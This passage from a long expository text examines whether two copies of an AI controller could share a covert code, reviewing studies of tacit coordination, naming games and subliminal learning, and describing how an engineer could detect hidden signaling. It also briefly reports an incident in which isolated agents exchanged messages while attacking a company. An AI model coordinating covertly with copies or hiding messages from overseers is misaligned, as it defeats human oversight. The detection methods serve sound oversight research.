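The radio agents that Sahai and colleagues called clones belong in the last row. Only the first row supports step 1 as it stands, and even there, identical weights guarantee identical probabilities only when the inputs are identical. South's input differs from north's because it includes its own gauge readings and its own owner's instructions. A language model also usually picks its words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so two copies can answer the same question differently.

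### How often copies would match

Suppose there are three possible codes, and that north chooses code k with probability p_k and south with probability q_k. If they draw independently, they match with probability

Σ_k p_k q_k.

Suppose both copies choose among three codes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, well above the one in three they would get by choosing uniformly at random, but they still start with different codes almost half of the time. If something in north's context, such as a maintenance note about its pump, shifts north's probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the copies match with probability 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.29, which is worse than choosing uniformly at random.

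Copies with the same probabilities match at least as often as they would by choosing uniformly at random, because their match rate is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never below 1/n for n codes. If their probabilities differ, the match rate can fall to zero.

Predicting the other copy helps only under certain conditions. The table assumes that a copy trying to predict the other knows the other's context perfectly.

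| How the copies choose | Same context | Different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Both draw at random from their own probabilities | 54% | 29% |
| Both take their own likeliest code | 100% | 0% |
| Both take the other's likeliest code | 100% | 0% |
| North takes its own likeliest code, and south takes north's | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, each copy correctly works out what the other would have done and adopts it, so they swap codes and still disagree. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow from step 2. When the contexts differ, one copy has to adapt while the other keeps its own choice, and the shared weights don't determine which one should adapt. South must also know what north's context contains. If south has never seen the maintenance note, asking "what would I do?" gives the answer for its own building.

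### Who sends and who listens?

Hofstadter also described a puzzle in which identical reasoning gets in the way. An eccentric trillionaire gathers 20 people and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends a telegram by noon the next day, provided that exactly one of them does. They may not discuss it. If they all reason alike and conclude that they should send a telegram, nobody wins, and nobody wins if they all conclude that they shouldn't. The best common strategy is for each to send one with probability 1/20. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then

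20 × (1/20) × (19/20)^19 ≈ 0.38.

North and south face a two-player version of the same puzzle. In each time slot, one of them should change the pressure while the other reads its gauge. Identical reasoners in identical situations might both move their valves, so that each gauge shows a mixture of two signals, or both wait, so that neither sends anything. If each sends independently with probability s, the probability that exactly one sends is 2s(1 − s), which is at most one half.

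The copies should always take the most likely code when they need to agree on one. Doing so raised the match rate from 54 to 100 percent when the contexts were the same. But they need independent random draws to divide the roles, because two copies with the same context and the same random seed would make the same choice in every slot.

Real buildings differ, and the copies could use a difference to divide the roles. Quinn's identical robots divided theirs by which one faced its partner first. That robot drove up close and became the follower. The controllers could let the one in the larger building send first, but each would have to know the other building's size and expect the other controller to use the same rule. Copies are more likely than controllers from different makers to arrive at the same rule, at least if their instructions are similar.

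Once the roles are settled, north still has to decide how to announce heavy demand, and south has to decide what a drop means. These are different questions, so a model that would announce heavy demand with a drop might, as a receiver, take a drop to mean light demand. Identical weights only guarantee that north would make the same mistake in south's position.

### Choices from a list

How much copies gain from their shared dispositions depends on how strong the model's preferences are. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured this for more than 20 models. They used questions from an earlier study of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions in each city. Each question offers a short list of options. Under "pick", the player chooses one. Under "guess", the player tries to name the option a partner would choose.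 Under "coordinate", both players earn points if they choose the same option.

The coordination index is the chance that two answers, drawn at random from all those given, are the same. If m_j of n answers name option j, it equals

CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For 100 answers that split 70, 20 and 10, the index is 5,300/9,900, or about 0.54. Multiplying this by the number of options gives the normalized index, which is about 1 for random answers and equals the number of options when all the answers are the same. In this example it is 1.61 out of a possible 3.

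Aharon and colleagues asked each model every question 90 times, in three orders. The table shows the average normalized index for people and for two families of models, with each family's answers pooled.

| Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
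| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In Nottingham, people clearly did better on "guess" and "coordinate" than the models the researchers pooled from three makers. Models from one family agreed with one another considerably more, because their answers varied less. Aharon and colleagues write that people in Nottingham still did better than models from a single family, but by their own averages the Llama models did better than people on both tasks.

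The comparison with people favors the models, because the human answers came from dozens of individuals, while the models' answers came from a few models that each answered many times. For copies, though, what matters is how often a model agrees with itself. The table may understate this, because each family contains two or three different models.

The results give less support to step 2. People matched far more often when they thought about a partner. In Nottingham, their normalized index rose from 1.20 under "pick" to 2.18 under "coordinate", while the Llama models' index rose only from 2.21 to 2.50. One question, with five options (win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing and win a trophy), showed the reverse. For that question, dividing the normalized index by five gives the chance that two answers match.

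| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 72% | 87% |
| Language models | 56% | 38% | 54% |

People mostly chose money once they had a partner to think about, but the models agreed least when they were trying to guess each other's answers. This result comes from only one question, but it suggests that the models matched because they had similar habits, and that predicting a partner added little.

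Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning didn't clearly help either, and sometimes made results worse. The model often wrote longer and longer justifications and then took the first option on the list. Other models did the same, explaining that another language model would probably choose the first option too. When the options were five places in North America, people converged on Florida, but the models almost always took whichever place came first.

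Two copies can coordinate well by choosing the first option if they see the list in the same order. If each sees its own shuffled list of five, they match only 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing. On the loop, identical software might list "drop" before "rise" in both buildings. Two copies that both used the first change listed to mean heavy demand would then share a code immediately. That code would depend on shared labels as much as on shared weights, since two different models with the same list and the same habit would do just as well.

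A hint in the prompt sometimes helped more than reasoning did. When the researchers told each model that it and its partner came from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, nearly all chose Saturday night from a list of five times of the week, and the index reached 4.74 out of 5. But whoever writes such a hint into both prompts has agreed on a method on the models' behalf.

In all these tasks, the models chose from a given list of options and didn't have to invent signals or assign meanings to them. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) came closer to a signaling game in *For Your Eyes Only*, where isolated instances sent and interpreted written descriptions. The study found that models coordinated better with instances of their own architecture than with instances of other architectures. However, those instances already shared a written language, which the controllers on the pipe don't have.

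### The naming game

Copies that start with different choices can still converge if they meet repeatedly. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with populations of 24 agents that all ran the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a "name" from a list of ten letters, which the researchers shuffled separately for each agent. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt explained these rules and listed the agent's last five interactions, including its partners' choices, but didn't mention that there was a population.

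The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. With every model except the oldest Llama, the whole population was using a single name by about round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from 26 letters.

In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 without any history chose Q with probability 0.492 and M with probability 0.508. Two copies would match with probability 0.492² + 0.508², or about 50 percent, the same as if each had tossed a coin. When the list contained the whole alphabet, however, agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start. Identical weights therefore helped copies agree at a first meeting only when the model strongly favored one name.

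After a match, the Llama 3.1 agents kept the successful name 99.4 percent of the time. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's name 97.3 percent of the time. In a population this spreads names around, because the next partner is usually somebody else. It would work badly for two controllers that only ever meet each other, since both would switch at once and mismatch again. According to the probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues report, such a pair would match on its second try only

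0.951 × 0.005 + 0.049 × 0.995 ≈ 5 percent

of the time. After three meetings, 22 percent of pairs would still not have matched, compared with 12.5 percent of pairs that tossed a coin each time. (The researchers didn't run this two-agent version, and the calculation assumes that the agents draw independently.)

The chance of a match would rise to 53 percent at the third meeting. By then each agent would have seen two mismatches, and Llama 3.1 leaned towards M when given that history. It had no such preference without a history. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the preference's effect on the population a collective bias. This bias made some names more likely to win than others, and the favored names varied by model. Identical weights can therefore help copies match, through preferences that appear only once the copies have a history. Testing one copy before any interaction would not reveal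 these preferences.

The same preferences can also upset an established code. In some Llama 3.1 populations where every agent had been using the less favored name, the agents switched to the favored one without outside pressure. In Llama 3 populations, a committed minority of 2 percent that always used the favored name was enough to make it replace the less favored one.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. They showed the rules of the game to 14 language models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified it as a coordination game, gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and often predicted that the players would converge. The models may have been reproducing research results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's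 update rule made it trivial for agents to repeat a name that had worked.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that repeating a successful name can prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs start with different names. When the researchers asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. Knowing the textbook two-player strategy therefore doesn't explain how the population converged, or why Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned a name that was working.

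The reply is convincing about populations but less so about two controllers, because the textbook strategy is the right one with a single partner. If copies have learned from their training data that they should repeat a success, they share useful background. Models from different makers trained on the same textbooks share it too, so this advantage doesn't depend on identical weights.

The naming game also leaves out most of what a code requires. The agents have to choose the same name, which doesn't stand for anything. No agent has information that another needs, and none has to decide whether to send or listen. Each agent's prompt also includes its partner's choice after every round, whereas north never sees what south did with its tanks.

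METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a shared board while they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The board was digital rather than physical, so the agents didn't have to work out which changes in their surroundings were messages.

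### Learning from another model's numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers written by another model, an effect they called subliminal learning. This can look like a private code between copies. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, it has four steps:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
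2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting weights. Under certain conditions, if the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so it becomes more like the teacher in other ways too. The researchers found little or no transfer between models that started from different weights.

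Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which kinds of similarity matter. They used small Pythia models, which exist in versions that differ only in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table gives the share of students that favored the target animal more than any control did, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

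| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, transfer occurred more often than chance would explain, so none of these similarities is necessary for it. But the effect was far stronger when both systems started as the same model, and sharing only a design led to little more transfer than sharing nothing.

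Other recent results mostly agree. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same data did so in only a few percent. These results come from one training run per setting. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found no transfer between different base models when the trait was skill at counting letters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants from one family, OLMo 3 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think. One variant's internal pattern for a trait helped to predict the number lists that the other wrote under the influence of that trait, though less than the other's own pattern did. A pattern from a different family didn't help.

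Subliminal learning therefore shows that a common base makes one model's output unusually effective for training another, but not that two running copies can read each other's numbers. The student changes because somebody trains it on thousands of examples, which alters its weights. When two copies only exchange lists of numbers, their weights stay the same. The teacher also doesn't write the numbers because of any effect they will have on the student, so the numbers are at most a cue under the definitions used for the loop.

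The information in the lists can be very crude. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then trained students on lists of numbers drawn independently at random with those frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in the OLMo models. At least in Pythia, much of the effect comes from a slight excess of some numbers rather than from any message in their sequence.

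Nief and colleagues also found that the acquired preference can depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a model's input. They trained a Qwen student to continue numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9 percent of the student's later answers about animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9 percent when the prompt identified it as Qwen. If each answer names one animal, two copies of this student, one with each prompt, would agree at most 3 percent of the time despite having identical weights. Ordinary preferences may depend less on a single line of text, but the result shows how badly step 1 can fail when the contexts differ.

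Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and they regard it as a by-product of training with the add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, found it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model.

The effect could matter on the loop if the owners retrained their controllers every month on records of the pipe's pressure. South's training data would then include north's valve movements, and south might pick up some of north's tendencies, more easily if both controllers started from the same base model. Nobody has tested this with pressure records. Even if south did become more like north, that would help it predict north but wouldn't settle what a drop in pressure means.

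## Telling a shared code from correlated behaviour

Suppose a winter's records from both buildings show that south warmed its tanks on four out of five mornings when north had forecast heavy demand, and waited on four out of five when north had forecast light demand. The controllers might have developed a code, but two controllers that each had an outdoor thermometer and never used the pressure gauge could produce the same records.

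### Matches without messages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2020 entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes two geysers, about a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but usually at almost the same time. Most people would suspect a common source underground, not a message from one geyser to the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this intuition into a principle. As the entry restates it, if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears among cases in which that cause is the same. Philosophers disagree about when the principle holds, but it gives the engineer a reason to look first for something that affects both controllers, such as cold weather.

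Ordinary control can also link the two records. South's pump works harder whenever north fills its radiators, so north affects south physically rather than through a code.

Systems can also behave alike because they learned the same thing, as two copies of one model have. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) describes an extreme case with twelve agents in three groups. Each agent separately learned its group's fixed random rule for turning eight numbers into one of four choices. The agents coordinated almost perfectly, although no information passed between them. Receiving the same numbers during the measurement would have correlated their internal states too, so the researchers gave each agent its own random numbers. Any remaining dependence would then point to a link between the agents. An engineer could do the same with two copies on the loop by giving them unrelated weather reports.

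### Mutual information

Mutual information, which Lo and colleagues' agents earned a reward for, measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a state X and an act Y it can be written as

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of state and act. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1 and the mutual information is zero.

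Let heavy and light forecasts be equally likely, and let south act rightly on 80 percent of mornings after either forecast.

| North's forecast | South warms its tanks | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under independence, each combination would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 ≈ 0.28 bits.

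If south were always right, its acts would give 1 bit. If it were wrong on 80 percent of mornings, they would also give 0.28 bits, because anyone who knew to reverse them would learn just as much. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) likewise constructs controllers that have identical information measures but opposite success at their task.

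Now remove the code. Half of all mornings are cold and half are mild, and each controller has an outdoor thermometer that classifies the morning correctly 88.7 percent of the time. North forecasts heavy demand when its thermometer indicates cold, and south warms its tanks when its own thermometer does. If the thermometers err independently, forecast and act match whenever both are right or both are wrong, with probability

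0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80.

All four probabilities match those in the table, so the mutual information is again 0.28 bits, even though neither controller responded to the other.

The engineer can check for this by comparing cold mornings only with other cold mornings. On those mornings, south warms its tanks 88.7 percent of the time whatever north has forecast, so the *conditional* mutual information, given the temperature, is zero. *D3HRL* (2025) uses this kind of check to remove spurious links from a learned map of causes.

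The check requires a good record of the common cause. Suppose the engineer has only a third thermometer, no better than the other two. On mornings it classifies as cold, both controllers behave as if it were cold 70 percent of the time, compared with the 64 percent expected if they were independent. The difference arises because some of those mornings are actually mild, and both controllers then tend to behave as if it were mild. After she allows for her own temperature reading, about 0.09 bits of mutual information remain between the controllers, which she could easily mistake for a message.

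The order of events doesn't distinguish a shared code from correlated behaviour either. If north's building has thinner walls, a cold front may affect it an hour earlier than south's, and north's valve will then predict what south does next. Transfer entropy measures how much one process's past helps to predict another, beyond what the other's own past reveals. It would be positive here, although north has no influence on south. LuValle and colleagues therefore distinguish predictive transfer from causal effect. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends transfer entropy to the meaning of text exchanged between people or machines, but this doesn't remove the problem of common causes. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) found that even in a simple model of coupled physical systems, information measures generally behave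 differently from the underlying mechanisms.

### Positive signaling without positive listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two kinds of evidence for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent would make it behave differently than a blank message would. Most measures in use at the time tested only for positive signaling.

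Lowe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents in simple games where their interests only partly overlapped. Each round had new random payoffs, which both agents could see in full. Each agent sent the other a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. The researchers measured "speaker consistency", the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action. In games with two actions per player, it was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random symbols, so the agents seemed to be signaling what they would do next.

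The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the partner saw it. Messages could no longer influence the partner, yet speaker consistency hardly changed.

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Symbols scrambled before the partner sees them | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
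| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. Each agent normally used one neural network to produce both its actions and its messages. To act well, the network had to group situations by the action they called for, and the message output drew on the same grouping. Symbols therefore matched actions even when the symbols were untrained. With separate networks, most of the match disappeared.

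Lowe and colleagues also changed the symbols in the normally trained pairs and recalculated the partner's action probabilities. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In 89.3 percent of two-action games and 99.9 percent of eight-action games, it was within 2 percent of its minimum, the value it takes when changing the symbol has no effect. The agents had little reason to respond to the symbols, since the payoffs they could both see already revealed nearly everything the symbols did.

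The researchers don't claim that this failure is common, but it could happen on the loop because one program produces both north's forecast and its valve movements. An engineer might be able to infer the forecast from the valve movements even if south never had.

Mutual information can also miss real listening. Suppose south has two tanks, A and B, and exactly one is empty at any time. South warms the full tank after a dip and refills the empty one after a rise, so every signal changes what it does. If each tank is empty equally often and the engineer records only which tank south worked on, her records will show no relation between the signal and the tank. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example to show why averaging over situations can hide an influence present in all of them.

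Some later work still relies on correlation for part of its evidence. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) scores positive signaling by how closely messages track what agents observe, but it also compares agents with and without communication. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tests receivers in games between language models that exchange numbers. It measures the mutual information between a receiver's action and the most frequent symbol in the message it received. To estimate what chance alone would produce, it reassigns whole message streams between runs. Receivers' decisions were associated with the numbers other agents had written, but random numbers presented in the same way had no effect.

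That is better evidence of listening than speaker consistency. In a repeated game, though, the sender's numbers may reflect earlier moves that the receiver also remembers. Reassigning the streams would break that connection too, so this test alone can't show whether the receiver is responding to the numbers or to its memory of those moves.

### Changing the signal and nothing else

To find out whether south responds to north's dips, the engineer can take over north's valve:

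1. She writes down the supposed code in advance. A one-minute dip at half past five means heavy demand, and south responds by warming its tanks.
2. On each test morning she tosses a coin to decide whether the valve makes the dip, regardless of what north has forecast.
3. She leaves everything else alone, including south's access to the weather, and compares mornings of similar temperature.
4. She compares how often south warms its tanks with and without the dip.

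The influence of the dip is

P(warms | do(dip)) − P(warms | do(no dip)),

where "do" means that somebody set the valve and didn't merely observe it. Because of the coin, the dip no longer has any connection with the weather, with north's forecast, or with a cause that the engineer hasn't thought of. LuValle and colleagues define a causal channel in much the same way, as the mutual information between a random intervention and the response.

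| Explanation for the 80 percent match | South warms after a forced dip | South warms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Both controllers react to the temperature | 50% | 50% |
| The controllers learned the same habits | 50% | 50% |
| South follows the code on 80 percent of mornings | 80% | 20% |

South's heaters might switch on automatically whenever the pressure is low. To test this, the engineer could draw the same amount of water at an hour that has no meaning in the supposed code. If south warms its tanks just as often, low pressure is enough to explain the response. If it warms them only after pressure dips at half past five, the code becomes more plausible, provided the heaters have no other setting for that hour.

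Lowe and colleagues warn against testing a channel by simply switching it off, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. Zhang and Emu (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using language models that pass internal numbers directly to another model instead of writing text. The receiver got no message, the real message, a message the sender had produced for a different problem, or one the receiver had generated itself with the same amount of computation.

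| Model and test | Total change in accuracy | Change with a message about another problem | Added by content about the right problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school arithmetic | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The figures are percentage points. In the first row, the messages have almost no net effect because two opposite effects nearly cancel out. In the third row, more than half of the improvement remains when the message is about the wrong problem. A large gain from opening a channel is therefore weak evidence that the receiver uses the message's content. Useful content also need not come from a partner, since in the first row's setting the receiver did about as well with a message it had generated itself.

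These experiments are small, and the way they separate effects is more useful than the particular numbers. The competition results come from a single run on 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 6.67 points is 0.42 to 12.50. The corresponding test on the loop would record a real dip on a heavy morning and replay it on a light morning. If the dip's form carries the message, South should then prepare for heavy demand.

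### Evidence about the sender

Suppose south passes the test by warming its tanks after dips decided by coin toss. It would also pass if it had only learned how showers affect the pressure. If an engineer opened the taps at random, south would respond to those drops too, but the drops that tenants cause are still only a cue. The test shows that the pressure change influences south, but not why north makes it.

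A study of flowers would face the same gap. Bumblebees can detect the electric fields around flowers and learn to use them to tell flowers apart, but Jasim, Khudair and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication*, note that nobody has demonstrated that these fields evolved for communication. They look for a chain of evidence covering the trait's production, its detection, the receiver's response, the consequences for the plant and, where relevant, adaptation.

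The engineer could first give north a false forecast while leaving its own heating needs unchanged. If the dips follow the forecast, they depend on north's information. She could then block south's responses in some months but not others, while north keeps learning. If the dips are signals, they should become rarer in the months without a response and return afterwards. Alternating the months helps her avoid mistaking a decline caused by spring for the end of a signal. The dispute over whether Quinn's robots were signaling also depended on whether a movement persisted because of its effect on the partner.

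If north has stopped learning, its dips will continue whether or not south responds, so the engineer has to examine how north came to make them. A training record in which the dips became common only after south began to respond, and in which they improved north's results, would support calling them a signal. If north already made the same dips when it ran alone, they probably began for another reason, though south's response could have helped keep them going later.

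*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes an experiment that tests sender and receiver together. The experiment changes the sender's internal state in some trials but not in others, and separately varies whether the feedback to the sender matches what it sent. It then measures whether the sender sends another message and what it sends. To test the receiver, it replaces the message with silence, an outdated message or another message from the same sender. For north, the equivalent of mismatched feedback would be a gauge reading suggesting that its dip had failed to register. If north repeated the dip, that would be consistent with trying to inform south, but it would be weak evidence on its own, because many controllers repeat any valve movement that seems to have failed.

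Mutual benefit isn't enough to make something a signal either. *Concentration-dependent activity of antibiotics in natural environments* warns that a bacterium's response to a chemical need not be communication, and it classifies an interaction as signaling when both sides gain. By that rule, a drop caused by showers would become a signal if south's warm tanks happened to help north. Under the definition in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, the drop would remain a cue, because its effect on south played no part in producing it.

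### Rare messages, slow pipes and long lists

If north forecasts heavy demand on only one morning in 100, or about once in a winter of 120 mornings, even a perfect code carries only 0.08 bits per morning. That is less than a third of what the two thermometers produced without a code, so mutual information is a poor guide to whether a code exists.

The engineer can force dips more often, but this may change the behaviour she is testing. If half of all mornings have a dip, and a coin toss determines which ones, dips no longer predict demand. If south keeps learning, it will eventually stop responding to them. She would do better to scatter a few forced dips among north's own, though the test will take longer.

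Slow changes also make the records weaker evidence. A cold spell lasts for days, and south's tanks may still be warm the next morning, so successive mornings are not independent. If each controller's record has a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, then by a standard approximation 100 mornings provide about as much evidence about the correlation between the two records as 22 independent mornings would. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) deals with this problem by shuffling its data in blocks, which preserves some of the dependence between neighboring observations. Its blocks were two steps long, which is too short to preserve the dependence across a week of frost.

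According to the same paper, estimates of information from small samples tend to be too high. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables, the estimate averages about 1/(2n ln 2) bits with n observations, or roughly 0.04 bits after 20 mornings. That bias is small compared with 0.28 bits, but searching through many variables makes the overestimate far larger.

The engineer doesn't know which feature of the pressure matters, and she could guess wrongly, as Bernard and colleagues did with their robots. Suppose she considers four features, ten ways of dividing each into two signals and five possible delays before south responds. That gives her 200 candidate codes. If none is real, and each matches south's act on any given morning with probability one half, a particular candidate will match on at least 16 of 20 mornings, or on at most 4, with probability 1.2 percent. If the candidates are independent,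 the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0118)^200 ≈ 91 percent.

She would then very probably find a "code" that seemed to work 80 percent of the time, in one direction or the other.

Testing the best candidate on new mornings removes most of this risk. With the code and its direction fixed in advance, chance alone would produce 16 or more matches on another 20 mornings 0.6 percent of the time. Searching more mornings would also have helped. With 100 independent mornings, the probability that any of the 200 candidates would match at least 80 times, or at most 20, by chance would have been less than one in four million.

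A test that finds no effect can be just as inconclusive. Zhang and Emu treated an effect as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within one percentage point of zero, and none of the content or partner effects they plotted met that standard. Suppose the engineer forces a dip on ten mornings and compares them with ten mornings without one, and south warms its tanks on six of the mornings with a dip and four of those without. The difference is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval from −23 to 63. South might be ignoring the dips or following a code on four mornings out of five.
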